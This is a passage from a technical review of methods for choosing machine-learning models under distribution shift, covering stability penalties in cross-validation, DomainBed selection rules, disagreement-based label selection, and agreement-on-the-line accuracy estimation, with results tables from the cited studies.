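*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* uses the same idea more cautiously. Cory-Wright and Gómez kept cross-validation error as the main criterion and added a penalty for instability. They measured instability by how much a model's loss on each example changes when one fold is left out of its training data. They chose the penalty's weight, which could be zero, by a further round of cross-validation.

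On 13 regression datasets, the penalty lowered the average test error by 5.6% for sparse linear models and 6.8% for decision trees. For the linear models, the published results show lower error on four datasets, higher error on five and no visible change on four. The four that improved have only 25 to 180 rows. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Averaging ordinary cross-validation over 20 random divisions of the data took about as long as using the penalty and lowered the linear models' error by 3.1%, although it raised the trees' error by 2.7%.

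Selecting mainly for stability gave much worse results. Cory-Wright and Gómez compared their method with an older rule, ESCV, which considers only models at least as simple as the one cross-validation picks and chooses the one whose predictions vary least across folds. ESCV found more stable models, but their test error was 24.7% higher than with ordinary cross-validation for the linear models and 27.2% higher for the trees. This agrees with the result for the two-halves rule in the mixed pool, although ESCV is also at a disadvantage because it compares models whose training data overlap.

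They prove that, in a simplified linear case with two candidate settings and large samples, the penalty lowers the expected error when the signal is weak relative to the noise and raises it when the signal is strong. In simulations, the penalty cut the error by up to 6% on the noisiest data and increased it by up to 2% on cleaner data. A developer usually doesn't know whether a dataset is noisy enough for the penalty to help, which is a good reason to choose its weight from the data. These tests, too, used random splits of single datasets.

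*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) applies a related idea to a single model at different points in training. Its method, Label Wave, tracks how much the model's predictions on the training set change and uses those changes to choose a stopping point before the model fits too many wrong labels.

### Using disagreement to decide what to label

A developer can also use disagreement between candidates to choose which inputs to label. If all the candidates give the same answer to an input, they are all right or all wrong, so its label can't change their ranking by accuracy. To find the most accurate candidate, the developer needs to label only the inputs on which at least two candidates differ.

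In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), the candidates disagreed on 21% of inputs on average, and labelling only those inputs identified the most accurate candidate in all 108 conditions tested. At that rate, someone with 1,000 unlabelled photographs would label about 210 instead of all 1,000. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) also combines the consensus among candidates with a small number of labels.

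This use of disagreement avoids the two-halves rule's error of treating agreement as a sign of being right. It identifies the best candidate but doesn't measure how good that candidate is, because the labels it skips are the ones that would reveal shared mistakes. It also works only when candidates are chosen by accuracy. When they were chosen by AUGRC, a score for models that can decline to answer when unsure, the skipped labels could have changed the winner in all 108 conditions.

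## Selection experiments that use several domains or unlabelled shifted inputs

The experiments with noisy labels split each dataset at random. A developer with data from several hospitals, cameras or image styles can instead split it by source, which researchers call a domain. A score gap between domains can reveal a spurious feature, such as the blue water, if that feature is more reliable in some domains than in others.

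### Penalising uneven error during training

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, built this idea into training. Ordinary training minimises the total loss on all the training data, whichever domain it comes from. Their method, V-REx, also penalises differences between domains. It minimises

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e$$

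where $R_e$ is the model's average loss on domain $e$, $m$ is the number of training domains and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0$ the penalty disappears, and with a very large $\beta$ almost nothing counts except evenness. The method assumes that future shifts will resemble the differences between the training domains but may be larger.

The main demonstration uses Colored MNIST, in which a model has to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. The labels are noisy, so a digit's shape gives the right label only 75% of the time. Its colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only colour therefore has training errors of 10% and 20%, while one that uses only shape has 25% in both. Ordinary training favours colour because its errors add up to 30%, against 50% for shape. The variance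 of the two errors is 0.0025 for colour and zero for shape, so if error rates stand in for losses, V-REx favours shape once $\beta$ exceeds 80.

Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%, close to the 73.0% of a network given only grey images. Low disagreement across splits accompanied robustness here because the splits differed in the feature that later changed. However, Krueger and colleagues took their settings from an earlier study and note that some results depend on tuning with test data, which a developer wouldn't have.

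Equal errors are also a sensible goal only if the domains are equally hard. Suppose the best possible boat detector has 5% error at a clear harbour and 20% at a foggy one. A strong penalty on unequal errors would push the error at the clear harbour up towards 20%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx can't distinguish unavoidable noise from underfitting, and it did badly in their simulations where the noise varied. They prove that equal errors force a linear model to rely on the true causes of the label, but the proof requires three different interventions on every input variable. Ten variables would therefore require 30 domains, and most image benchmarks have about four.

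### DomainBed's three selection rules

A developer who uses V-REx still has to choose $\beta$ and the other settings without data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that some earlier papers didn't explain how they made such choices, so they may have used test data. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine training methods, and compared three selection rules:

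- **Training-domain validation** keeps back part of each training domain, pools these parts and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new data resembles the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without one of the training domains and scores it on that domain. After doing this for each domain, the developer chooses the settings with the highest average score and retrains on all the domains. This assumes that the new domain comes from the same population of domains as the old ones.
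- **Test-domain validation** chooses by accuracy on labelled data from the new domain. A developer can't do this in practice, but it shows whether the pool contains better models than the other rules find.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated each domain in turn as the unseen one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains. IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, is a method related to V-REx for finding features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

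| Selection rule | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the rules. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx, which was not among the original nine methods, on four of the datasets with training-domain validation. Its average was within a tenth of a point of ordinary training's.

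The Colored MNIST results suggest one reason. IRM produced networks that largely ignored colour, but these were selected only when validation used the test domain, not the training domains. *Fishr* (2021) explains that training-domain validation can select a model that uses the spurious feature if that feature predicts the training labels better than the real one does. A developer can therefore train with a penalty on uneven error and then lose the benefit by choosing settings based on pooled accuracy.

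Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than pooling, even though it seems to imitate the real task more closely. For ordinary training, the gap was 3.2 points. Most of that came from Colored MNIST, and the average gap on the other six datasets was 0.8 points.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites several studies that found this, including one from 2025 in which ordinary training, with better tuning, beat all the recent methods on DomainBed. The paper also identifies an exception where the right label for the same input differs between domains. In that case, a model given each input's domain can do strictly better than one trained on pooled data.

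Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that when there are only a few domains, developers can't check the guarantees of methods that remove differences between domains. These methods may also discard information needed in the new domain. Combining several networks, or averaging one network's weights over the course of training, has beaten ordinary training by a clearer margin than these methods have.

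In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video and sound, and selected all of them by training-domain validation. They summarise the gains from specialised methods as marginal, but the gains varied by task. The best method led ordinary training by one point in sentiment analysis and by eight in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). It is hard for a developer to know which method to use, because the one that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on motor faults.

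Most of these methods balance signals instead of penalising differences between domains. JAT, which trains a network to make its features look alike across domains, is closer to the hypothesis. It beat ordinary training by 3.2 points on the kitchen videos with sound, 1.0 on motor faults and 0.5 on sentiment. Even if these gains hold up, JAT changes how the network trains, so they don't show that a developer should choose among finished models by their evenness across domains.

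### Choosing the settings with the steadiest accuracy

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule for selecting settings partly by how steady their accuracy was across domains. For each of 64 settings, Zaveri trained models with one training domain left out at a time and measured their accuracy on that domain. The steadiness score was the mean of these accuracies minus their standard deviation. The rule was to keep the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy and then choose the one with the best steadiness score.

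Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Zaveri then fixed the rule and tested it on TerraIncognita, which has wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and SVIRO, which has images of the interiors of ten car models. These two datasets gave 14 tests, one for each unseen domain.

In all 14, the rule found settings with a better steadiness score than those that pooled validation chose. Five of these choices did better on the unseen domain and nine did worse. The average gain was 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96), with the two datasets weighted equally. The rule gained 2.7 points at one wildlife camera and lost 4.3 in one car model. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but the rule would have required many extra training runs without reliably improving performance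 on the unseen domain.

An earlier experiment selected models by weighting mean accuracy and worst-domain accuracy equally. Compared with pooled validation, accuracy was 0.12 points lower on PACS, where the interval included zero, and 0.34 points lower on product reviews (interval 0.05 to 0.65).

Zaveri measured the accuracy of all 64 settings on the unseen domains of the two development datasets. The table gives each criterion's rank correlation with that accuracy and its mean regret in percentage points.

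| Criterion | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation accuracy | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mean accuracy on left-out domains | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

Subtracting the standard deviation made the ranking worse on both datasets but nearly halved the regret from selecting on left-out domains. Steadiness was therefore somewhat informative about the top candidates, though not enough to beat pooled validation. The high correlations are probably partly due to how widely the candidates varied, since the best setting beat the median by 3 to 10 points. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) reports poor correlations between validation accuracy and accuracy on unseen domains across independent training runs on PACS and TerraIncognita.

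A steadier model can have higher expected error on a new domain. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model with 30% error in every domain to one with no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the rest. The first model has the higher steadiness score (70 against 50), but if the next domain is drawn at random, the second has the lower expected error (25% against 30%). The first is the better choice only for a developer who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. Even then, the observed domains may not include the worst one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model's worst accuracy on observed domains can be a very poor guide to its worst accuracy overall.

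In a related experiment, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*) used calibration as the second criterion for choosing among saved versions of networks from 540 training runs, some of which used V-REx. When they chose by calibration alone on Office-Home, they got the untrained version in about 95% of runs, with an accuracy of about 2%. An untrained network gives each class a similar low probability and is right about as often as that probability implies. It is therefore well calibrated but useless, which is the same problem as with the constant predictor.

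Liu and colleagues avoided it by considering only versions within half a point of the best validation accuracy. On Office-Home and TerraIncognita, this improved the predicted probabilities and changed accuracy on unseen domains by 0.21 points (−0.06 to 0.50). Using a second criterion only to break near-ties limits both the harm and the benefit it can have.

### Steady features instead of steady scores

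A better result came from looking inside the models. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured how much a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer, vary across training domains. For each feature, they compared its distribution in different domains among images with the same label. A feature that responds to blue water, for example, would take very different values for boats in a harbour and boats in a boatyard. The distance between two distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. They took the largest distance over all labels and pairs of domains, and averaged this over the features to get the model's variation $V_f$. Their criterion picks the model with the highest

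$$\text{Acc}_f - r_0 V_f$$

where $\text{Acc}_f$ is validation accuracy. They set $r_0$ to the standard deviation of accuracy divided by that of variation, calculated among models within ten points of the best accuracy. This puts the two quantities on a similar scale.

Ye and colleagues tested the criterion on three datasets with four domains each, leaving out one domain at a time. For each of the 12 setups, they trained 200 models with five training methods and various settings. The table gives the average accuracy on the unseen domain.

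| Dataset | Chosen by validation accuracy | Chosen by accuracy and variation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 1.66 |
| Office-Home | 67.09% | 68.09% | 1.00 |
| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 0.63 |

The criterion chose a better model in nine setups, a worse one in one, and the same model in two. This is the best evidence for choosing a model by some form of steadiness, and it comes from real changes of domain. It is still fairly thin, because three setups account for almost three-quarters of the total gain and each result is the accuracy of a single chosen model, with no interval. It also tests the original hypothesis only indirectly, because the criterion measures feature variation, which can differ greatly between two models with identical scores on every split.

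The theory behind the criterion requires that features stay fairly steady in new domains if they are steady across the training domains and help to tell the classes apart. Among about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home, some barely varied across the training domains but varied a lot in the unseen one. This stopped being a problem only after Ye and colleagues excluded features that did little to tell the classes apart.

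No such criterion can work if all the training domains share the same coincidence, as with the hull and the blue water. In a similar example from Ye and colleagues, every training image of a 0 has a red background, every training image of a 1 has a blue one, and the new domains reverse the colours.

### Discarding the networks that disagree most

Because prediction disagreement requires no labels, a developer can also measure it under the new conditions, as Nikolaou suggested. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, had already tried a stricter version, which looks for the largest disagreement on any possible input instead of counting disagreements on a sample. It works as follows:

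1. Train several networks on the same task with different random numbers, and keep those that do well under the training conditions.
2. Describe the new conditions by giving a range for each input. Let $\Psi$ be the set of all inputs within these ranges.
3. For each pair of networks, find the largest distance $d$ between their outputs on any input in $\Psi$.
4. Give each of the $k$ networks a disagreement score, the average of its largest distances from the others:

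$$\text{DS}(N_i) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\, \max_{x \in \Psi} d\big(N_i(x), N_j(x)\big)$$

5. Discard the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate the scores among the rest, and repeat until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds has passed.

The third step uses formal verification, in which software either finds an input that meets a condition or proves that there is none. Amir and colleagues use it to check whether the outputs of two networks can differ by at least a given amount. They then test a larger amount if the outputs can differ that much and a smaller one if they can't, halving the remaining interval each time.

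They tried this on three control tasks and one arithmetic task. In Cartpole, a network balances a pole on a moving cart, and the new platform was about four times as long as in training. In Mountain Car, a network drives a car out of a valley, and the new goal was further up the hill. Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its starting rate was at most 1.5 times the connection's capacity in training, and up to eight times in the new conditions. The arithmetic networks learned to add two of ten numbers between −10 and 10, and were then tested on numbers between −1,000 and 1,000.

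| Task | Networks | Good under new conditions | Kept | Good networks kept | Chance that a random choice is all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 18% |
| Aurora | 16 | 7 | 3 | 43% | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 8.3% |

Every network the method kept was good. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the chance that the same number of networks picked at random would all be good. The chance of this happening on all four tasks is about one in 60,000. The method also discarded around half of the good networks, but that hardly matters to a developer who needs only one. The arithmetic test was easier than it looks, because Amir and colleagues built the pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks, leaving out the mediocre ones.

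Methods of finding disagreements that took less computation than verification were less reliable. When 1,000 random inputs replaced verification, some bad networks survived selection in Mountain Car and in one of two sets of Aurora networks. In Cartpole, the trio of networks whose outputs varied least on 10,000 random inputs included a bad one. A random sample can easily miss rare inputs on which two networks differ sharply.

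Verification takes a lot of computation, however. Cartpole took 48,000 queries, some of which ran for hours, even though the networks were small. The developer also has to describe the new conditions as input ranges, which is easy for the length of a platform but hard for photographs of a boatyard. Ranges of pixel values wide enough to include those photographs also include almost every other image.

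### When good networks disagree or bad ones agree

The method assumes that good networks make similar decisions, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. Amir and colleagues call this the Karenina hypothesis, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. Their results fit it. In Cartpole, 11 of the 16 networks were bad, so the method would have selected bad ones if they had made similar mistakes. Among the Cartpole networks it discarded, the average largest distance was 8.4 between two bad ones and 4.0 between two good ones. For one set of Aurora networks, the two averages were proportionally much closer, at 26.2 and 20.7.

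The first half of the assumption fails when a task has several good solutions. One controller might get the car out of the valley by rocking back and forth, and another by taking a single long run-up. They would choose different actions at many points, so the method could discard either. Amir and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Bad networks are more dangerous when they make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of 16 networks share one wrong strategy and the other six share the right one, and the distance between two networks is 1 if their strategies differ and 0 if they match. Each bad network then has a disagreement score of 6/15, or 0.4, and each good one has 10/15, or 0.67. The first round discards four good networks and the second discards the remaining two.

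Classifiers are more likely than controllers to agree on a wrong answer. A controller outputs a number that can be wrong by any amount in either direction, but two binary classifiers that are wrong about the same input always agree. The problem remains with more classes. When Jiang and colleagues tested their photograph-trained networks on cartoons, the majority answer was often wrong, and a network that gave the right one would have counted as disagreeing.

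## Surveys of many models in which agreement tracks accuracy under shift

Disagreement between one pair of models on new data is an unreliable guide to their error, but a large pool of models provides more evidence. Across many models, accuracy on new data often rises very regularly with accuracy on familiar data, and agreement between pairs of models tends to follow the same pattern. A developer can measure agreement without labels and use it to estimate accuracy on the new data.

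### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbour to large image networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on test data from its training source against its accuracy on data from another source. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for.

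| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet images of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
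| Computer-drawn objects | The same with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines are straight on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as the step from 50% to 84%. With slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the line is

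$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case, where the inputs of two classes scatter evenly around two opposite points in a high-dimensional space. A shift multiplies the distance between the points by $\alpha$, multiplies the scatter by $\gamma$, and moves the points in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one a linear classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects the classifier's accuracy. The probit of the new accuracy is then close to $\alpha/\gamma$ times the probit of the old accuracy. If that ratio is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 92% and one with 84% falls to about 76%.

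The same theory predicts that the linear relationship will fail if the shift changes the shape of the scatter as well as its size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when it varied in the same way as the images. Other exceptions included a different split of the wildlife photographs and a set of tissue images from a new hospital, on which models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

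### The score gap on a straight line

Where accuracy on the new data has a linear relationship with accuracy on the familiar test data, the gap between training and test scores does not help in choosing a model. Two models with the same test accuracy should do equally well after the shift, whatever their training scores. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation, training time and the amount of training data, all of which can widen or narrow the gap, and found that the models' accuracies changed but stayed on the same line.

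The gap between familiar and new data is no better as a selection criterion, even for a developer who has the labels to measure it. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a line for CIFAR-10.2 with a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. It implies these accuracies:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93.3% | 5.7 |
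| 95% | 83.6% | 11.4 |
| 80% | 64.0% | 16.0 |
| 60% | 46.3% | 13.7 |
| 30% | 24.5% | 5.5 |

A developer who picked the smallest gap would choose the model with 30% accuracy over the one with 99%.

A model above the line isn't necessarily useful either. Miller and colleagues point out that a developer can lift a model above it by replacing some of its answers with random guesses. If half the answers of the 95% model become guesses among ten classes, its accuracy falls to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and 46.8% on CIFAR-10.2. The line predicts only 40.6% on CIFAR-10.2 for a model with that CIFAR-10 accuracy, so the damaged model looks unusually robust.

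The lines do support choosing the model with the highest test accuracy. For shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its re-creation CIFAR-10.1, Miller and colleagues conjecture that models with ordinary training stay within one percentage point of the line. If so, the chosen model's accuracy on the shifted data is at most two points below the best model's, ignoring sampling error, because the chosen model could be up to one point below the line and the best model up to one point above it.

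However, the candidates must all fall on the same line. Networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10 formed a separate line and lost less accuracy on the re-created data. If a pool mixes them with networks trained on CIFAR-10, the model with the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy may not be the most accurate after the shift.

### Agreement on the line

A developer can't plot accuracy on new data without labels for it. Baek and colleagues therefore plotted agreement, which is one minus prediction disagreement. They used at least 150 neural networks on seven of their eight main shifts and 50 on the other, and found three regularities:

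- When accuracy on new data follows a straight line, so does agreement.
- The two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept.
- When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either.

On the satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, with intercepts of −0.163 and −0.121. On the tissue images, $R^2$ was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The slopes matched less closely on CIFAR-10.2, at 0.768 for accuracy and 0.839 for agreement, a difference too large to be due to chance.

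This relationship differs from the equality that Jiang and colleagues studied. A pair's agreement can be far from its accuracy and still lie on the line, and the copies don't need to be calibrated. The pattern held between networks with different architectures and between saved versions from a single training run. Baek and colleagues had no explanation for it, and they found it only in neural networks. In their fog experiment, random forests and nearest-neighbour models lay on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement followed a different line.

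### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers can use the matching lines to estimate accuracy on new data. Suppose a developer has three boat detectors (D, E and F), labelled validation photographs from harbours, and unlabelled photographs from boatyards.

1. Score each detector on the harbour photographs. D gets 95%, E 90% and F 84%.
2. Count how often each pair agrees on each set of photographs, and convert the results to probits.

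| Pair | Agreement, harbours | Agreement, boatyards | Probits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | 92% | 82% | 1.41 and 0.92 |
| D and F | 86% | 75% | 1.08 and 0.67 |
| E and F | 83% | 71% | 0.95 and 0.55 |

3. Fit a line to the three pairs of probits. Here the slope is 0.79 and the intercept −0.19. If the points are far from any line, the method gives no reliable estimate.
4. Apply the line to each detector's harbour accuracy. D's 95% has a probit of 1.64, and $0.79 \times 1.64 - 0.19 = 1.11$, which corresponds to 87%. The estimates for E and F are 79% and 72%.

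Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also takes account of how far each pair's agreement is from the line. For models $h$ and $h'$, it sets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(u_h + u_{h'}\big) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{new}}) + a\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(v_h + v_{h'}\big) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{old}})\Big]$$

where $v$ is the probit of a model's known accuracy on familiar data and $u$ that of its unknown accuracy on new data. If a pair agrees less on the new data than the line predicts, the estimates for both models fall. Three detectors give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution here is 87%, 79% and 73%. With more models there are more equations than unknowns, and the developer takes the best overall fit.

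Baek and colleagues compared both versions with several rivals. Thresholded confidence uses a single model's predicted probabilities. If the model is right on 90% of the validation examples, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed, then estimates accuracy as the share of new examples above that level. Raw agreement uses the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

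| New data | ALine-S | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Cell images | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Wildlife (no clear line) | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
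| Tissue (no clear line) | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

Over all eight shifts with a clear line, including two not in the table, the average error is 1.5 points for ALine-D, 1.9 for thresholded confidence and 5.7 for raw agreement. ALine-D's lead over thresholded confidence is small, but thresholded confidence did worse on weak models and offers no comparable way to check in advance whether to trust it.

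A developer with only one model can compare versions saved during its training. This gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

### What agreement adds to choosing a model

Baek and colleagues propose checking whether agreement on new data is linearly related to agreement on familiar data and, if it is, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data. The amount of disagreement doesn't affect the choice. ALine-S can't change it either, because a line with a positive slope keeps the models in the same order. ALine-D can reorder them slightly.

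A rule that picked the models with the least disagreement could do badly in the same pool. Suppose the developer adds a near copy of F, the weakest detector. F and its copy would almost always agree, in both harbours and boatyards, so this rule would choose one of them, while the rule of Baek and colleagues would still choose D.

The check can also pass when it shouldn't. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified two-layer network that predicts a number. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the second. The paper measures disagreement as the squared difference between two networks' predictions, and derives how this disagreement changes under shift when the network and its data are very large.

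If two networks have different random weights, more hidden units than training examples and no regularisation, their disagreement follows an exact line, whether or not they share training data. The line has the same slope as the one for error, but its intercept can differ, which would bias an estimate of accuracy. With regularisation, the relationship is only approximate. If the networks share their random weights and differ only in their training data, their disagreement does not follow a line.

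Lee and colleagues then trained such networks on real images. Disagreement followed a line on all three datasets, but error showed no clear trend on the tissue images or on a small version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions. They attribute the lack of a trend to changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, which can't affect disagreement. If kayaks were labelled as boats at the boatyard but not at the harbour, the difference would change the detectors' accuracy but not their agreement.

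This conflicts with the third regularity, at least outside the deep networks for which Baek and colleagues reported it. A straight agreement line is therefore evidence, but not proof, that validation accuracy will rank the models correctly.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to a task, often with only light further training (fine-tuning). Copies that start from the same foundation model remain very similar, so they may make the same mistakes. Saxena and colleagues (*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, 2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: random starting values for the final layer, a different order of training examples, and a different random 10% of the training data.

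Only varying the random starting values reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. When copies differed in either of the other two ways, they agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had fallen. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score.

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
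|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

This result bears directly on the hypothesis, because training copies of a model on different parts of a dataset is the obvious way to measure disagreement across splits. Here the copies agreed steadily under shift because of what they shared, and a developer who took that agreement for robustness would have been too optimistic. The theory of Lee and colleagues is consistent with this, since its one case without a linear relationship is where networks share their first layer and differ only in their data.

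Saxena and colleagues also combined copies of language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families. These all lay on roughly the same line, so a developer could pool them. With suitably varied pools, ALine-S had an error of 11.8% on product pictures, compared with 84.2% for thresholded confidence. On ImageNet-V2, thresholded confidence was better, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-S. The comparison left out shifts where agreement didn't follow a clear line. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning, which is how many people now use language models.

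### ODP-Bench and other ways of ranking models without labels

Early tests of these methods relied heavily on corrupted images. ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, covers a wider range, with 1,444 trained models, 29 shifted datasets and ten methods of predicting performance without labels. It scores each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies, pooling different architectures where possible.

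The method based on agreement lines had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, the most of any method. Thresholded confidence reached that level on 19, and a method that compares the predicted mix of classes with the known mix in the validation data reached it on 18. Averaged over all the datasets, the correlation was 0.67 for agreement and 0.68 for thresholded confidence, so agreement has no clear overall lead.

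Agreement tracked accuracy worst on the tissue images, and next worst on two datasets where a spurious feature had changed. In CelebA, a set of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and the test uses blond men. The correlation was 0.16 on that test and −0.53 on chest X-rays of ill women. To check whether the narrowness of these test groups caused the low correlations, Yu and colleagues tested each class of PACS separately. Those correlations were between 0.68 and 0.92, which suggests that the spurious features caused the low correlations on the portraits and X-rays.

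A high correlation over all the models can also hide a poor ranking of the top ones. In one test with changed backgrounds, thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. The benchmark's ten methods don't include plain validation accuracy, so it can't show whether agreement ranks models better than the scores a developer already has.

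Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, compared models' full sets of predicted probabilities instead of only their top answers. On the 22 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 where agreement followed a clear line, the Hellinger distance between these probabilities gave the lowest estimation error in 17 cases. The errors aren't fully comparable, because the paper defines error differently for each measure. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, including those without a clear line, ordinary agreement had the lower median error, at 8.1% against 10.2%.

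Other methods need only one model's predictions. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) found the nuclear norm the most reliable of 12 such measures, both for estimating one model's accuracy on several datasets and for ranking several models on one dataset. The nuclear norm is calculated from the table of a model's predicted probabilities, and it is high when the model is confident on each input and spreads its answers over many classes. In ODP-Bench, however, it had a correlation above 0.7 on only seven of the 29 datasets, so its success seems to depend on the choice of models and shifts.

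A model can be confident, spread its predictions over many classes, and still be wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's own predictions become less reliable as evidence under shift, and also uses a separate foundation model to estimate performance.

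## Models that match on familiar data and diverge on new data

The straight lines in those surveys come from models whose accuracy on familiar data varies widely. When a developer trains one model several times, the resulting candidates score almost equally on familiar data, so the line predicts almost equal accuracy on new data. On some tasks, however, their accuracy on new data differs greatly.

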